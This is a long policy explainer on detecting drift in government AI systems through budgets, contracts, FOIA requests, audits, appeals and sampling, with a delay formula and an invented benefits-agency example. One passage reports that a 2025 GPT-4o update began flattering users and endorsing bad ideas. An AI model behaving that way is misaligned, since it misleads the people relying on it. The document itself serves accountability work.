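| AI use case inventory | Yearly | About five weeks after agencies submit it |
| Simple FOIA request | On request | 49 days on average |
| Complex FOIA request | On request | Up to 100 days for three in four; more than 200 for one in ten |
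| FOIA appeal | After a refusal | 94 days on average |
| Inspector general audit | Irregularly | More than 13 months for most audits at Homeland Security |
| Inspector general's summary to Congress | Twice a year | Up to four months after the period ends, by law |
| GAO report | When Congress asks or a law requires it | Varies; 18 months for the DOGE audit |

The budget cycle takes the longest from start to finish. Planning begins about 18 months before the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), so work on fiscal 2027 started in spring 2025. Agencies usually send their requests to OMB in September, and the president's budget is due in early February. Fiscal 2027 ends on September 30, 2027, and audited accounts should follow that November. The budget papers due in February 2028, about 34 months after planning began, will show what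 agencies actually spent.

Congress gets one earlier update, the Mid-Session Review, which the president must send by mid-July. It summarizes substantial changes in the current year's obligations. A switch from staff to software inside one agency's account would rarely be large enough to appear there.

Contract data shows changes much sooner, except at the Defense Department, which withholds its entries from the public for 90 days to reduce risks to military operations. If the department signs an AI contract on January 2, an outsider can first see it in early April.

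#### Information requests

FOIA waits vary widely between agencies. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) puts the average for simple requests at 49 days in fiscal 2025, up from 44 a year earlier. Fifty-eight agencies averaged 20 days or less. The Education Department, which lost more than half its FOIA staff, averaged 171 days, according to Marshall's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Marshall adds that many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with book-length deadlines.

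A request for an AI system's instructions or decision logs will often count as complex, because staff may have to search several places or consult other offices. Agencies finished 75% of complex requests within 100 days, but that figure mostly reflects Homeland Security, which processed 61% of all requests, many of them from people seeking their own immigration files. Reason's *The Freedom of Information Act Is Failing Due to Government Bloat* (2025) gives an average of 267 days for complex requests in what was probably fiscal 2023, and that average appears to count every agency equally. The Defense Department averaged about 200 days in fiscal 2024, according to Blutstein (2025) in *FOIA News*.

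Appealing a refusal adds more time. An average simple request followed by an average appeal takes 143 days, or nearly seven months if the Justice Department counts working days, as FOIA's deadlines do. Social Security decided its appeals in 10 days on average, while the Defense Department took 195. A quick answer may also be of little use, since agencies replied to 30% of the requests they processed by saying they had no records.

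The wait depends partly on what the requester asks for. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey in which current and former FOIA staff named emails as the hardest records to process. One respondent's agency tells requesters to expect a 12-month wait. A requester in a hurry can put emails in a separate request and suggest that the agency release documents in batches.

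#### Audits

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* measures timeliness by asking congressional staff whether GAO's products were on time, not by how long they took. Of those who answered, 98% said they were. An audit that took 18 months could count as on time if the staff had agreed to the date.

GAO's *The Report Process* lists the stages of an audit. Auditors wait until staff are available, then spend about three months designing the audit. They carry it out, send the agency a draft, and publish the report about 14 days after the agency comments. The members of Congress who requested the report can delay its release for up to 30 more days.

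The audited agency controls how long it takes to review and comment on a draft report. According to GAO, the Defense Department took 23% longer to comment on GAO's drafts in late 2024 than it had two years earlier, and its security reviews of those drafts took 58% longer.

The evidence in a report may also be older than the audit. In April 2026, GAO described the growth of federal AI by comparing 2023 with 2024, although agencies had begun posting their 2025 inventories in January. GAO had used the same two years in a July 2025 report on generative AI, when those were the latest years available.

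The most detailed figures on inspectors general come from Homeland Security, whose inspector general's office set a limit of 397 days per audit in August 2021. GAO examined 50 audits, which ran to September 2024, and found that the office missed the limit in 34 of them. The median overrun was 139 days, so a typical late audit took almost 18 months.

The office blamed the delays on late comments from the department and slow access to data. GAO calculated that prompt comments would have brought only two of the 34 audits within the time limit. The office has not measured the effect of slow data access, but it could be large. Some parts of the department take 90 days or longer to refuse direct access to a database, and the inspectors then have to ask for copies of the data.

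The summaries that inspectors general write for Congress twice a year can also be slow to appear. Those for the second half of fiscal 2025 took 106 days to reach the public, twice the usual time, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The 43-day shutdown probably explains part of the delay, and most departments have since returned to their normal timing. Homeland Security's summary took nine months.

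### A formula for the delay

Suppose a record appears every T months, each issue comes out L months after the period it covers, and each issue has a chance p of revealing the drift. The average detection delay in months is then:

T/2 + L + T(1 − p)/p

Drift can start at any point in a reporting period of T months, so on average T/2 months remain before the period ends. The outsider then waits L months for publication. If each issue has probability p of revealing the drift, an average of (1 − p)/p issues come out before one reveals it, and each adds T months to the wait.

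| | Annual report | Monthly spending data |
|---|---|---|
| T, months between issues | 12 | 1 |
| L, months to publication | 4 | 3 |
| p, chance that an issue reveals the drift (assumed) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wait for the period to end | 6 | 0.5 |
| Wait for publication | 4 | 3 |
| Wait through issues that reveal nothing | 28 | 9 |
| Average delay | 38 months | 12.5 months |

The values of T and L come from the timings above, and the lag for spending data is Defense's 90 days. The values of p are assumptions, and they affect the delay most. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the annual report's delay from 38 months to 18, while publishing the report on the last day of the year it covers would save only four months. If p were 0.1, the delay would be 118 months. The Labor Department took seven years to report its apprenticeship breach, so delays of a similar order do happen.

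The comparison also favors monthly data. If each monthly issue has a 10% chance of revealing the drift, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 12 issues will reveal it, against 30% for the annual report. If a year of monthly data were no more likely to reveal the drift than one annual report, each issue would have only about a 3% chance, and the average delay would be about 37 months. Publishing the same information more often therefore saves little time. Monthly data helps when it contains something an annual total hides, such as a sudden jump in payments to one supplier.

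The delay also varies widely around the average. With p at 0.3, the first annual report reveals the drift in 30% of cases, after about 10 months. Just over half of cases are detected by the second report, at about 22 months, but 17% are still undetected after the fifth, at about 58 months.

Some drift may never appear in a given kind of record. Suppose half of all cases have a 0.6 chance of showing up in each budget justification, and the other half involve no spending and so cannot show up there. The average chance is still 0.3, but outsiders would find the first half after about 18 months and never find the second. For the cases that involve no spending, checking a different kind of record helps more than waiting for the next budget justification.

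Audits usually have a high p, but they are rare. The Homeland Security inspector general carried out 13 projects focused mainly on USCIS from fiscal 2019 to 2024, according to GAO, or about two a year for an agency with roughly 22,000 staff. If the agency had ten programs and inspectors covered them in turn, each would get an audit about every 55 months. With a 13-month audit and a p of 0.8, the average delay would be about 54 months, longer than for the annual report. In practice, inspectors respond to tips and run department-wide audits, so a program that draws many complaints would probably get attention sooner.

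### Models change faster than reports

The main AI suppliers now replace their models several times a year. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, GPT-4.1 in April, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released new versions of Claude in February, May, August, September and November. By late 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2.

An agency doesn't have to adopt every new model, but it can keep an old one only while the supplier offers it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers in July 2025, less than five months after launch.

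A model can also change while keeping its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. The company reversed the update within days. Suppliers also sell fixed, dated versions, so an agency can choose when to switch. An outsider can check whether the contract specifies one, or at least requires notice of changes.

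If an agency's model changes every four months, the agency will have used nine or ten models in 38 months. An outsider who finally sees the drift in an annual report could not tell which model caused it without the version history.

The formula also assumes that the drift lasts until someone finds it, but a fault in one model may end sooner. Suppose a benefits agency refuses 20% of claims, a new model raises that to 30% for four months, and the next model corrects the fault. The rate for the whole year would be about 23%, which could pass for ordinary variation, and the following year's report would show no sign of the fault. Monthly figures would show the jump clearly.

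Sometimes the whole system is no longer in use by the time a report appears, as happened with Rotterdam's welfare model and two Federal Emergency Management Agency tools that GAO reviewed.

Old findings can still matter, because legal duties change much more slowly than software. A law that requires averaging a claimant's earnings over a year may stay the same for decades. If the agency's written instructions cause one model to misread that law, later models can repeat the error. Missing logs and untested safeguards can also remain after a model is replaced. People whom an old system wrongly refused are still owed money, as the Australian refunds showed.

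Findings about a particular model version go out of date faster. If auditors measured an 8% error rate on a model the agency dropped a year ago, that figure is poor evidence of the current model's error rate. To keep their findings current, auditors can save their test cases and run them on each new model.

Agencies can also take years to act on a finding. GAO now measures the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out within five years, and the latest figure is 77%. An agency that changed its model every four months would use 15 models in those five years.

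### Ways to shorten the delay

Auditors can publish urgent findings before they finish, as the VA inspector general did in a warning about chat tools. VA acted on the warning, but this is only one case, and the office has since stopped issuing such alerts.

Members of Congress who request a GAO report, or their staff, can ask for a briefing on preliminary findings at any point, so a journalist may learn more from the requesting member's office than from GAO.

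Deadlines seem to have helped a little at Homeland Security. Its inspector general's office finished 79 of 102 audit projects (77%) within a year in fiscal 2017 but only seven of 67 (10%) in fiscal 2020, according to GAO. After the office adopted a 397-day limit, about a month longer than a year, 16 of 50 audits (32%) met it.

#### Continuous auditing

In continuous auditing, auditors test decisions as an agency makes them instead of reviewing a sample long afterwards. An auditor could do this without checking more cases. Suppose 1% of a benefits agency's refusals are wrong, and a model update raises the share to 8% overnight. An auditor who re-decides 400 refusals once a year would measure the new rate well, but could discover the change up to a year late.

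If the auditor instead re-decides eight refusals a week (416 a year), eight weeks yield 64 cases. With an 8% error rate, there is about a 90% chance that at least three of the 64 are wrong, compared with under 3% at the old 1% rate. Three wrong refusals in eight weeks would therefore be a good reason to investigate. The auditor could not yet say exactly how high the error rate was, but would know which week's changes to ask about.

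Governments already use a version of this to catch fraud. In 2025 Congress added nine years to the life of an analytics center that inspectors general set up to oversee pandemic spending. After GAO criticized the Small Business Administration's pandemic loans, the agency began automatically screening applications against tax data and fraud warnings from its other programs. GAO found that the tighter controls saved $16.6 billion by stopping loans to ineligible or fraudulent applicants, but it counts those savings among its own achievements and so has an interest in a high figure. The checks were also aimed at dishonest applicants, so they are weak evidence that continuous auditing would catch an agency misapplying the law.

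Auditing decisions continuously would require standing access to the agency's decision logs, including model versions and instructions. Homeland Security's reluctance to let inspectors into its databases suggests that some agencies would resist giving that access.

#### More frequent publication

For AI inventories, with a lag of about a month and a p of 0.3, the formula gives an average delay of 35 months if the inventory is published yearly and 18 months if it is published every six months. The 18-month figure assumes that each half-yearly issue is as informative as a yearly one, which is plausible if the agency updates every entry. The July 2026 update to the Homeland Security inventory is some evidence that extra editions help, because without it outsiders would have learned at least six months later that ICE's translation tool was already in use.

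Agencies can also publish records before anyone asks for them. FOIA offices posted 115% more records this way in fiscal 2025 than in 2024, according to the Department of Justice. The law requires agencies to post releasable records that people have requested three or more times. If three people request the same month's decision log from a benefits agency and the agency releases it, everyone else should be able to download it. The next month's log is a new record, but requesters can argue that the agency must post it too, because the rule also covers records likely to attract further requests.

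## Combining the records: a worked example

Publishing one record more often can shorten the detection delay, but outsiders rarely have to rely on a single record. Budget papers, contracts, registers, released files and audits each cover a different part of an agency's work, so reading them together should reveal more drift. How much more depends on whether they all draw on the same data. The example uses an invented benefits agency.

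### An agency that refuses valid claims

The law requires the agency to decide each claim accurately within 60 days of filing. The agency receives 100,000 claims a month. In 2026 its AI system refuses 20,000 of them a month and decides 88% of claims on time, while the target in the performance plan is 95%. On January 1, 2027, staff rewrite the system's instructions to stress the target. From then on, the system refuses any claim that still lacks a document on day 59.

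This affects 8,000 claims a month that the agency would otherwise have decided late. Of those, 6,000 come from people who qualify and 2,000 from people who don't, whom the agency would have refused anyway. The on-time rate rises to 96%, and monthly refusals rise to 26,000. The system lists the reason for each new refusal as "claimant did not supply documents", so every entry in the database is true.

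Some US states face a similar temptation. From October 2027, most states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the main US food aid program, and each state's share will depend on its payment error rate. That rate counts over- and underpayments but not refusals of eligible families. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) explain this in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* and say some states have tried to lower their rates partly by making benefits harder to get. Both work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the cost-sharing. SNAP participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million since the law requiring it passed, but that law made other cuts too, so the fall is weak evidence of wrongful refusals.

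### The records in order

The outsider starts with the baseline and notices that the plan's target omits the word "accurately", which appears in the law. The outsider therefore tracks the on-time rate alongside a number that would get worse if the agency cheated, such as the share of refusals that cite missing documents. The performance report comes out around February 2028. Fiscal 2027 contains three months of the old practice and nine of the new, so the reported on-time rate is 94%, which looks like honest progress that just missed the target.

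The budget justification, due the same month, repeats the 94% as a reason to keep funding the system. The benefit account is more informative. Approvals fell from 80,000 to 74,000 a month in January 2027, which cut the year's total by nearly 6%, though officials can plausibly attribute the drop to a stronger job market. The technology tables show no change, because rewriting the system's instructions costs almost nothing.

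Contract data appears fastest. Suppose the agency had amended its supplier's contract in December 2026 to pay a bonus for reaching 95%. USAspending.gov would list the amendment within days, with a date, an amount and a description such as "claims support services". The bonus would appear only in the contract, which the outsider could then request by number.

Payment terms matter in a real program too. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to review doctors' requests for advance approval of certain treatments, and they earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, disclosed this arrangement when it invited companies to apply. CMS also says it adjusts the companies' pay for the quality of their decisions. According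 to a guide that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS, the adjustment for low scores is only 5 to 10%. The companies earn nothing for a refusal that is reversed on a patient's appeal. That is a stronger safeguard, but it only protects patients who appeal.

The January 2028 AI inventory adds little about the invented agency. Its entry, unchanged from the year before, correctly describes a high-impact system in operation since June 2025, with monitoring in place and a right of appeal. The entry is useful to the outsider mainly because it gives the system's name.

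In March 2027 a legal aid clinic tells a reporter that several clients were refused exactly 59 days after filing. In mid-April the reporter requests the system's decision log and every version of its instructions. If this is one of the three in four complex requests that agencies finish within 100 days, the files arrive by late July. The log shows a few hundred refusals on day 59 in December and more than 8,000 in January, and comparing the two versions of the instructions explains the increase.

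Getting records rarely goes so smoothly in practice. EFF sued in March 2026, and CMS's warning letters to the WISeR companies became public on October 27, nearly ten months after the pilot began. Other files showed that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months and that one, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. The files did not show how many refusals were wrong, and EFF says important questions about the AI remain unanswered. In the United Kingdom, the information regulator had to order the benefits department to release a report on the quality of disability assessments done by phone, according to Disability News Service's *Information Commission orders DWP to release secret report* (2026).

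The last step is the audit. If the inspector general opens one in May 2027 and takes 13 months, the report comes out in June 2028. Auditors who check paperwork would find a signed impact assessment. If they instead re-decided 400 refusals drawn at random from one month's 26,000, they would find about 92 wrong, not counting the ordinary errors any agency makes. Some independent findings come sooner. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that GAO took less than five months to conclude that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, and that CMS should have sent it to Congress first.

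For the first year, only the released log shows the drift, and the reporter asked for it because of a tip. Someone who read only the scheduled publications would have thought the agency was improving.

### Two other kinds of drift

The same steps give different results when the agency moves money or neglects a duty. In the table's first case, it spends $20 million meant for call-center staff on fraud software. In the second, claimants still get the right benefit, but the system stops sending investigators referrals about employers who under-report wages, because each referral slows the queue.

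| Record | Money moves to software | Employer referrals stop |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The committee report asks for more call-center staff | The law requires referrals, but the plan has no target for them |
| Budget | Pay falls and software spending rises | Money recovered from employers falls |
| Contracts | A new purchase, within days if the description is clear | Nothing |
| Register | Perhaps a new entry for a fraud tool | Nothing |
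| Request | The spending plan and emails about the switch | Referrals by month |
| Audit | A breach, if the move crossed a legal limit | The missing referrals, if auditors look for work not done |

Budget and contract records work well in the first case, and an outsider could reconstruct the events within weeks. The agency may not have broken any law, since it can usually move money within a program without telling Congress.

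The second case is much harder to detect, because claimants have nothing to complain about and the employers benefit. An outsider would find it only if they had written the duty into the baseline and then requested several years of referral counts.

### When the records agree

By early 2028 the performance report, the budget justification and the inventory all describe the invented agency's system as working well. But they aren't independent evidence, because all three rely on the same case database. The first two take the on-time rate from it, and the inventory's "monitoring" consists of staff watching that rate on a screen. If the database has no way to mark a refusal as wrong, none of the three can reveal such errors.

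This example assumes that each of the three checks has a 0.3 chance of revealing the drift when the underlying data are sound, and no chance when the data are faulty. It also assumes a 0.6 chance that all three rest on the same faulty data.

| Records | Chance that at least one reveals the drift |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 |
| Three, with a 0.6 chance of shared faulty data | 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.26 |
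| The same three plus a fourth from the same data | 0.4 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 0.30 |
| The same three plus one independent record | 1 − (0.74 × 0.7) = 0.48 |

The independent record is no better than the others, with a 0.3 chance of revealing a problem, but adding it raises the combined chance by 0.22, while adding another self-report raises it by 0.04. No number of self-reports from the same data can raise the combined chance above 0.4.

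These inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. If the chance of shared faulty data were 0.2, the three records together would have a 0.53 chance of detecting the problem, and adding the independent record would raise it to 0.67. The gain is smaller but still worthwhile. A record can also be less independent than it looks. An inspector general who sampled only refusals "on the merits" would miss every claim the system had refused for missing documents.

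### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose a committee's staff run these checks on 100 agencies, of which five are drifting. The checks flag a drifting agency half the time and a sound one a tenth of the time. On average they flag 2.5 of the five drifting agencies and 9.5 of the 95 sound ones, so about one in five flagged agencies is drifting.

The staff could put the 12 flagged agencies through a second, unrelated check with the same rates. That would leave about 1.25 drifting agencies and 0.95 sound ones, so more than half the remaining flags would be right, but the two checks together would miss about three-quarters of the drifting agencies. If the second check used the same data as the first, the same innocent cause could trigger both.

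UK disability benefits provide a real example of an ambiguous flag. The share of new Personal Independence Payment claims that succeeded fell from 43% to 37% in the year to April 2026, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Human case managers decide these claims. They may have become stricter than the law, but new claims also rose by 15%, and a surge may bring in weaker cases. The department adds that changes to the deadline for returning a form can affect the rate. A reader cannot choose between these explanations without looking at cases.

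Comparing refusal rates from different stages of review can by itself create a flag. In Texas, the WISeR pilot approves about 62% of requests at first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Its refusal rate is therefore about 38% at the first stage and 16% at the second. Traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of such requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research group. The Texas program therefore looks stricter than traditional Medicare at the first stage and more lenient at the second. The pilot also covers different treatments, so even a comparison of matching stages is rough.

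A flag is a good reason to ask the agency for an explanation and a sample of cases, but it is too weak to publish as a finding.

### Records that the agency does not write

#### Appeals

Judges and appeal panels look at individual cases, so their decisions can expose errors that the agency's own data miss. But the overturn rate depends on whether you divide by hearings or by all assessments. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that in April to June 2026, claimants won 67% of PIP hearings and 45% of hearings on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. When a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn, the government answered 3%, according to UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026).

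Both figures are correct. The 67% covers people who persisted to a hearing, and they probably had better cases than most. The 3% covers every initial decision, including those that nobody challenged, and it leaves out cases where the department changed its own decision. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal. Only 34% of those who had finished that step for an initial decision went on to appeal, and the department conceded 19% of the appeals before a hearing.

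The same problem is worse in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, and KFF found that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals. The reversal rate doesn't show whether the true error rate is closer to 9%, which assumes that every refusal nobody appealed was correct, or to 81%, which assumes that those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

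Some people never get the chance to appeal. In February 2026, CMS told Zyter, the WISeR contractor in Arizona, it had learned that no decision letters had gone out to patients or doctors. Zyter blamed technical problems and said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of the month. Such a failure would reduce the number of appeals and might make the agency look better.

Reversal rates are also slow to change. The average UK benefit appeal was 37 weeks old when the tribunal closed it, so drift that began in January would hardly affect the rates before the fall. The number of new appeals would rise sooner. If a tenth of the 6,000 people the invented agency wrongly refuses each month appealed, the tribunal would receive 600 extra cases a month, starting within weeks.

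#### Re-deciding a sample

Sampling refusals at random avoids the bias toward people who appeal. In US unemployment insurance, investigators in every state re-examine at least 150 refusals of each of three types a year and conduct new interviews. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over ten years were improper. For refusals based on a worker's past earnings, the 2023 rate was 11% nationally, 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. The re-examinations also help identify causes, such as the wrong wage records that accounted for 98% of the errors in Georgia's earnings-based refusals.

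An error in a case does not always mean the decision was wrong. About 97% of California's earnings refusals contained an error, but in most cases the worker would not have qualified anyway. Federal error rates for SNAP also include procedural errors. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives an error rate of 44.5% for decisions to refuse, end or suspend benefits in fiscal 2023, counting late letters and missed procedures, but the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases.

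One state's estimate can be imprecise because the sample is small. In a U.S. Department of Labor report template, investigators in an imaginary state re-check 128 refusals and estimate that 11.6% were improper, plus or minus six points. With that margin, the true rate could double from 6% to 12% without the estimates clearly showing it. Having an outside auditor repeat some of the states' checks would also help.

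#### Complaints

Complaints can arrive very early. WISeR began on January 1, 2026, and on March 17 CMS wrote to Virtix that it had received multiple complaints from medical providers. CMS also mentioned blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Outsiders had to wait for the lawsuit to get this warning, but an ombudsman who published monthly complaint counts by program and subject would have given it to them in the spring.

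The number of complaints is hard to interpret because it may rise when an agency gets worse, when a campaign tells people how to complain, or when AI makes complaining easier. The content of the complaints is more useful. Ten unconnected claimants who all mention day 59 are better evidence than a 10% rise in complaints overall. Hospitals and doctors have staff who can file complaints, which may be why the WISeR problems surfaced so quickly, but people refused a small benefit often have nobody to file for them.

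#### Test applications

GAO tests the federal marketplace for subsidized health insurance by submitting applications for invented people. The marketplace approved all four applicants for 2024, according to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025). For 2025, it had approved 18 of 20 as of September, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). Tests from 2014 to 2016 had similar results, which suggests a lasting weakness. GAO warns that the results cannot be generalized to everyone who enrolls.

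These applicants were deliberately ineligible, to test whether the marketplace would catch them. To detect wrongful refusals, testers need applicants who meet every rule. The choice of cases also matters a lot. The invented agency wrongly refuses 6% of claims, so 20 ordinary test claims would have a 71% chance of producing at least one wrongful refusal, which would look like an isolated mistake. If all 20 claims instead lacked one document until after day 59, the system would refuse them all on the same day.

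An auditor has legal cover to file test claims, but a journalist who files a false claim may be committing fraud. Journalists can instead ask real claimants, perhaps through a legal aid clinic, to record when they filed, what the agency asked for and what it decided.

#### Data from recipients and banks

People who receive payments or services keep their own records. In April 2026 the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals about WISeR. Hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. The survey covers one state, and hospitals have an interest in fewer reviews, but CMS had no part in producing the figures.

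Banks could supply something similar for cash benefits. A bank that counted first deposits from the invented agency would see the number of new recipients fall by 7.5% in early 2027, without relying on the agency's reasons for refusing people. The bank would not know whether fewer people had applied or the agency had refused more of them, and it would miss anyone paid by check. It could share only totals, to protect customers' privacy.

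### Changes that would help most

Five changes would do the most to improve these records. Each has a supporter or a working precedent, and most have met an objection.

| Change | Who supports it or already does it | Cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Re-decide a random sample of refusals every quarter and publish the results | The Labor Department requires weekly samples for unemployment claims; O'Rourke urges states and advocates to use the results | Skilled staff time |
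| Publish monthly refusals, reasons and reversals for each automated system | Democrats in Congress and EFF want more data on WISeR | The IRS refused to publish extra wait times because they would confuse people |
| Keep a dated, public list of model versions and instructions | O'Keefe and colleagues raise the idea of live updates to Congress; the UK register asks for the model version | Suppliers' trade secrets; people could game the rules |
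| Make agencies answer auditors' requests | GAO, which says the law already gives it the right | Agencies cite an "undue burden" and pending lawsuits |
| Publish binding spending plans | The watchdog groups that sued the White House budget office | The budget office says publicity makes its exchanges with agencies less candid |

The first change would help claimants most. If a sample of re-decided cases had a 0.8 chance of revealing wrongful refusals, adding it to the three self-reports would raise the chance that at least one of them would do so from 0.26 to 0.85. It would not help with the call-center money or the missing employer referrals. Spending plans and monthly counts of work done are better for those.

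The workload looks modest for an agency that handles 1.2 million claims. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026) puts the burden of the program's checks at 10.2 hours, apparently per case. At that rate, re-deciding 400 refusals a quarter would take about 16,000 hours a year, or nine full-time staff. An auditor should draw the sample from all refusals, whatever reason the system recorded for them.

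Monthly figures for each system would cost less, because the agency already has them. In June 2026 congressional Democrats wrote to CMS asking for more WISeR data (Olsen 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). They were in the minority and could not compel an answer, but on January 3, 2027 they take control of both chambers and can issue subpoenas. Publishing figures quickly does lead to mistakes. The UK tribunal service has withdrawn one of its data files while it investigates errors, and says it may have overstated its 129,000 open benefit cases by about 5,000.

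Even with better records, the invented agency would still have a reason to refuse people on day 59, because each refusal would count as a success under the target. SNAP already has a published measure of wrongful refusals, but Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that states face no comparable penalty for them. They want Congress to delay the cost-sharing and eventually repeal it. A smaller change would be to count wrongful refusals in the error rate that sets each state's bill, so that a state could no longer save money by turning eligible families away.
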